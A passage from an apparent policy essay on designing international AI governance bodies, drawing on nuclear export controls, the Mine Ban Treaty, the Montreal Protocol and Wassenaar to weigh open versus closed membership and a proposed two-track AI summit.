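However, Moscow and Washington were restricting what they sold to others, and the group did not cover their own arsenals. The Soviet Union was also not yet a major nuclear exporter, so it gave up little trade. By analogy, the United States and China should find it easier to agree on keeping dangerous AI from terrorists or third countries than on slowing their own laboratories. But Chinese companies release so many open-weight models that China today may be less like the Soviet Union than like France in 1975, which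 had an export business to protect.

Discipline weakened as the group grew. Russia sold nuclear fuel to India in 2001, and nearly all the other members thought the sale broke the rules. When China joined in 2004, it disclosed its existing reactor deals with Pakistan but not its plans for more. In 2010 it told the group, without offering proof, that an earlier agreement covered two further reactors. In 2008 the United States pressed reluctant members into making an exception for India, which it saw as both a partner and a customer.

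Two of these three countries were founders, so the larger membership does not fully explain the loss of discipline. The 2017 paper gives several other causes, including competition to sell reactors and declining American influence. A body can therefore lose its discipline when its leading members' interests change, regardless of whom it has admitted.

### Going ahead without the great powers

Landmine negotiations are one of the clearest cases of a group agreeing on much more once the most reluctant states were gone. In 1996 the United States, Russia and China took part in a conference that worked by consensus and placed limits on mines without banning them. Canada then invited the countries that wanted a ban to negotiate one separately, under rules that let them adopt a text by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, mainly so that it could keep mines in Korea, and did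 not sign when the others refused. The resulting Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its parties to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines.

The treaty may also have influenced countries that never joined. For many years the United States made no new anti-personnel mines and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002 (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). But the United States had made no legal commitment, so a president could easily change the policy. In late 2024 the Biden administration agreed to send mines to Ukraine, and in December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed the geographical limits on American use.

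By 2025 the treaty had 166 parties. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June, and Finland and Poland followed over the summer. The demining charity MAG dates the Baltic exits to 27 December, with Finland due to leave on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five countries border Russia and gave its invasion of Ukraine as their reason. Ukraine, which is also a party, tried to "suspend" the treaty. The other parties replied that the treaty has no provision for suspension, and it doesn't let a country at war withdraw.

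The five states that withdrew made up only 3 per cent of the membership, and Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) still describes the treaty as effective. But they were among the members for which giving up mines had become riskiest. Most of the remaining members have no hostile army on their border and can keep the promise at little risk. Even if Russia had joined, the five might still have withdrawn, since a government that invades its neighbour may not respect a ban on mines.

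In AI, the counterparts of Finland and Poland would be countries whose companies compete directly with Chinese or American ones. A strict treaty could attract a hundred governments that have no frontier developer to restrain, then lose France or South Korea as soon as the competition became serious. Six months' notice of withdrawal may be reasonable for a landmine treaty, but an AI company can release several models in that time, so the exit clause would also need care.

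### Giving outsiders a reason to join

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, also began without some important countries. China and India stayed out at first, though both expected to use far more of these chemicals as they grew richer. The founders gave outsiders three reasons to join. Members could not buy the chemicals from nonmembers, so staying out meant losing customers. Developing countries that joined had ten extra years to comply. From 1990, a fund also paid for their factories to switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

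*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the Montreal Protocol's success to its clearly defined scope. An AI agreement could copy this, for example by covering only models above a certain capability. Other features would be harder to reproduce. Relatively few companies made the ozone-depleting chemicals, and the leading ones could profit by selling the replacements, but no safe substitute for a frontier model performs as well. The Montreal fund also paid countries to give up something harmful, whereas an AI fund that paid for computing power would probably make its recipients' AI more capable as well as better supervised.

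The Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement were also meant to start small and widen, but outsiders had no part in drafting them and could expect little help if they joined. Domestic opposition probably did more damage than the mistrust that Adan blames for their failure. Negotiators had kept the drafts secret from the public and other governments, and in both cases leaks turned campaigners against the text. The counterfeiting agreement needed six ratifications to take effect, but only Japan ratified it.

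A closed AI negotiation would face the same danger if its result needed parliamentary approval. The summit declarations have avoided this because they change no laws, but that is also why they achieve so little. Allies who want a binding agreement would do well to publish their drafts, even if they keep Chinese diplomats out of the talks. They can withhold the technical details of attacks and still disclose the obligations they want legislators to accept.

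### Comparing five combined designs

Governments can use different memberships for different purposes. The table compares five ways to combine the advantages of open and closed forums. The last column matters because it bears on whether each design could be adopted.

| Design | Objection it answers | Closest trial | Who must agree to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed sessions at one summit | A rival would learn secrets or weaken the text | Bletchley and Seoul | The host |
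| Admission in stages | A club of allies would stay narrow | Nuclear Suppliers Group, Wassenaar | The existing members |
| Different duties in one agreement | The least willing member limits everyone | Montreal Protocol | All parties |
| Open science, restricted test results | Shared knowledge could help attackers | The international scientific report and the safety institutes' network | The states and companies that hold the results |
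| Two-track summit | Large meetings lose their focus | None in full | A core of leading AI countries |

### Open and closed sessions

Bletchley split its programme this way, and Velasco and colleagues note that Seoul kept the same format. This format is the easiest of the five to arrange because a host can send two sets of invitations.

It is just as easy to abandon, because the next host may have other priorities. Paris and New Delhi each put one main declaration to all participants. The design can also fail if all the important business moves to the closed session. A rival invited only to the speeches may stop sending anyone with authority, and the summit would then lose the contact between officials that justified the invitation.

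Hosts could reduce this risk by dividing sessions by subject and closing only those whose content would help an attacker. The Seoul summit came close to this when it put thresholds for severe risks on the agenda of the wider meeting.

### Admission in stages

In a staged body, the founders write the rules first and publish a test that applicants must pass before they get the benefits. This answers the complaint that a club excludes too much of the world, provided the test is genuine and the founders don't change it.

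India's experience shows how politics can interfere with admission. India applied to both Wassenaar and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Wassenaar admitted it in December 2017, but the nuclear group has repeatedly turned it down. The formal reason, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, is that India has not joined the NPT. But China was also still opposed at the end of 2016, when American pressure may have won over nearly every other reluctant member, according to *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*. China does not belong to Wassenaar, so it had no vote there.

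Members also use admission decisions to bargain over other issues. By 2015 China was linking its position on India to its own bid to join a separate group on missile technology, a bid Washington opposed. Other members worried that India, once admitted, would block Pakistan, and a former chairman, Rafael Grossi, had to get India to agree in principle that it wouldn't. When a body admits members in stages and decides by consensus, each new member can veto the next applicant, so the body gets harder to widen as it grows. Letting a large majority decide on admissions would reduce this problem.

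The safety institutes' network could admit China in stages. A Chinese institute might begin with public benchmarks, move on to joint tests of open-weight models after a year or two, and see sensitive results only much later, if ever. To qualify, it might need its own testers, published methods and a record of reporting incidents. China's association, CnAISDA, would probably not have qualified in 2025, when it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own.

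That failure would be useful if it led China to pay for real testers. But if the United States would refuse a Chinese institute however good it was, China would soon realise that the test was a pretence and have no reason to prepare for it. Members would also need to keep checking a new member after admitting it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group examined China's existing deals when China joined, but could do little about later ones.

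### Different duties in one agreement

The theory of breadth and depth suggests that a reluctant member does less harm if states can make different commitments in the same agreement. The Montreal Protocol did this well by giving developing countries an easier timetable with a fixed end date. Without that date, their lighter obligations could have become permanent.

States could also reach the same standard by different methods. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) call this "functional equivalence" in *Pragmatic pluralism*, a study of 327 documents on AI from the African Union, ASEAN, the G20 and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. To reduce bias in AI systems, for example, APEC favours testing new rules on a small scale, while the African Union wants training data that represents African cultures. An agreement could set the outcome and let each government choose how to reach it.

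The idea is attractive for AI because China and the United States are unlikely to adopt the same laws, but the evidence is weaker than the term suggests. Turobov and colleagues compared what the four bodies wrote, using a language model for the initial coding and people to check the quotations. This can show that governments worry about similar problems. Showing that different rules produce equivalent results would require measuring how biased the systems are in each region.

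Checking would matter even more for frontier models. If the United States relied on outside testers and China on its own regulators, each would want proof that the other's system caught the same dangers. Even if the two systems were fully equivalent, a leading country might still refuse to do more than its rival. In that case, governments could make the stricter duties conditional, so that the United States would accept longer delays before release only once China had accepted them too.

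### Open science with restricted test results

In this design, an open body publishes general evidence on risks, a common definition of an incident and basic testing methods. A trusted group separately exchanges the details that would help an attacker.

Two institutions already do roughly this for AI, although nobody designed them as a pair. The International AI Safety Report gives every government the same evidence, and the safety institutes can share more sensitive results among themselves. Nuclear suppliers have long worked in a similar way. They published their guidelines in 1978, and NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* lists information-sharing among members as one of the group's practices. American and Soviet cooperation over South Africa shows that a trusted group can include a rival when the subject is a third country.

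The hardest cases are in between. Suppose the British institute finds that a Chinese open-weight model gives real help with a biological weapon. It could warn Beijing without saying how it got the answers, but Beijing might suspect a commercial trick and ask for proof. The developer would need the details to prevent the same fault in its next model, yet anything the British told the company could reach the Chinese government. As a compromise, the institute could share the verdict and the type of danger immediately, and give the exact prompts only to a few named specialists. The British would still have to weigh the risk of sharing the prompts against the danger of leaving the fault in place.

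Restricted sharing also depends on the goodwill of whoever holds the information or the model, as the American order of June 2026 showed.

### The two-track summit

Velasco and colleagues published the most detailed combined design in January 2025, a month before the Paris summit. The 30 contributors included Yoshua Bengio, researchers from Beijing and Shanghai, Google DeepMind staff, and Henry de Zoete, who had led Britain's work on Bletchley. They did not all endorse every recommendation.

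Their Track 1 would deal with the dangers and governance of the most capable AI. Members would qualify by their AI capabilities, their authority over leading developers, their experts or their regulations, and the group would review these tests periodically. The suggested list has 15 countries and the EU:

- Australia, China, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea
- Canada and the United States
- France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom
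- The United Arab Emirates

The leading AI companies would also take part, possibly as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would discuss how advanced AI can serve the public.

Track 1 members would choose each host two years ahead and keep a multi-year plan for their own agenda. The host would set the agenda for Track 2. The previous, current and next hosts would work together, and a small permanent staff would keep records. Officials and experts would meet between the annual summits to review progress. These arrangements would give the series the continuity it has lacked.

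The summits have not adopted the proposal. It came too late to change the Paris summit, and New Delhi did the opposite, seeking as many signatures as possible on a single text. We therefore don't know whether governments would accept the list, let alone whether it would produce stronger agreements.

The plan's shorter list of members saves time and answers the complaint that a large meeting loses its focus, but it doesn't make a reluctant rival any more willing. In the invented example from the theory of breadth and depth, a core of the leader, the rival and State C would produce 90 per cent of the risk. If all three had to agree, the rival would still limit them to a depth of 2, for an effect of 1.8, compared with the 2.0 that all five states could achieve together.

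The choice of members would also cause resentment. No African or Latin American country is on the list, though Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all attended Bletchley. Those countries would discuss AI's benefits in Track 2 while others decided how to handle its dangers. The list is reasonable for frontier models but a poor fit for biological design tools, which could come from almost anywhere. Track 1 could invite more countries when it discussed such tools.

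Choosing a host would also be awkward. Velasco and colleagues want neutral venues so that the major AI powers will come, but only Track 1 members could host. Most of the 16 are American allies, which leaves perhaps India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as hosts that both the United States and China would be comfortable with.

The proposal has members vote on who hosts but gives no rule for adopting Track 1's declarations, which would probably matter more than the membership list. If the core needed everyone's consent, China or the United States could block anything serious, as Russia has done at Wassenaar. If willing members could publish a stronger text without the others, as 27 governments did in Seoul, the rival could attend but not block them. In the invented example, the four willing states would then get their full 4.2, and the rival would have heard their reasons and could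 sign later.
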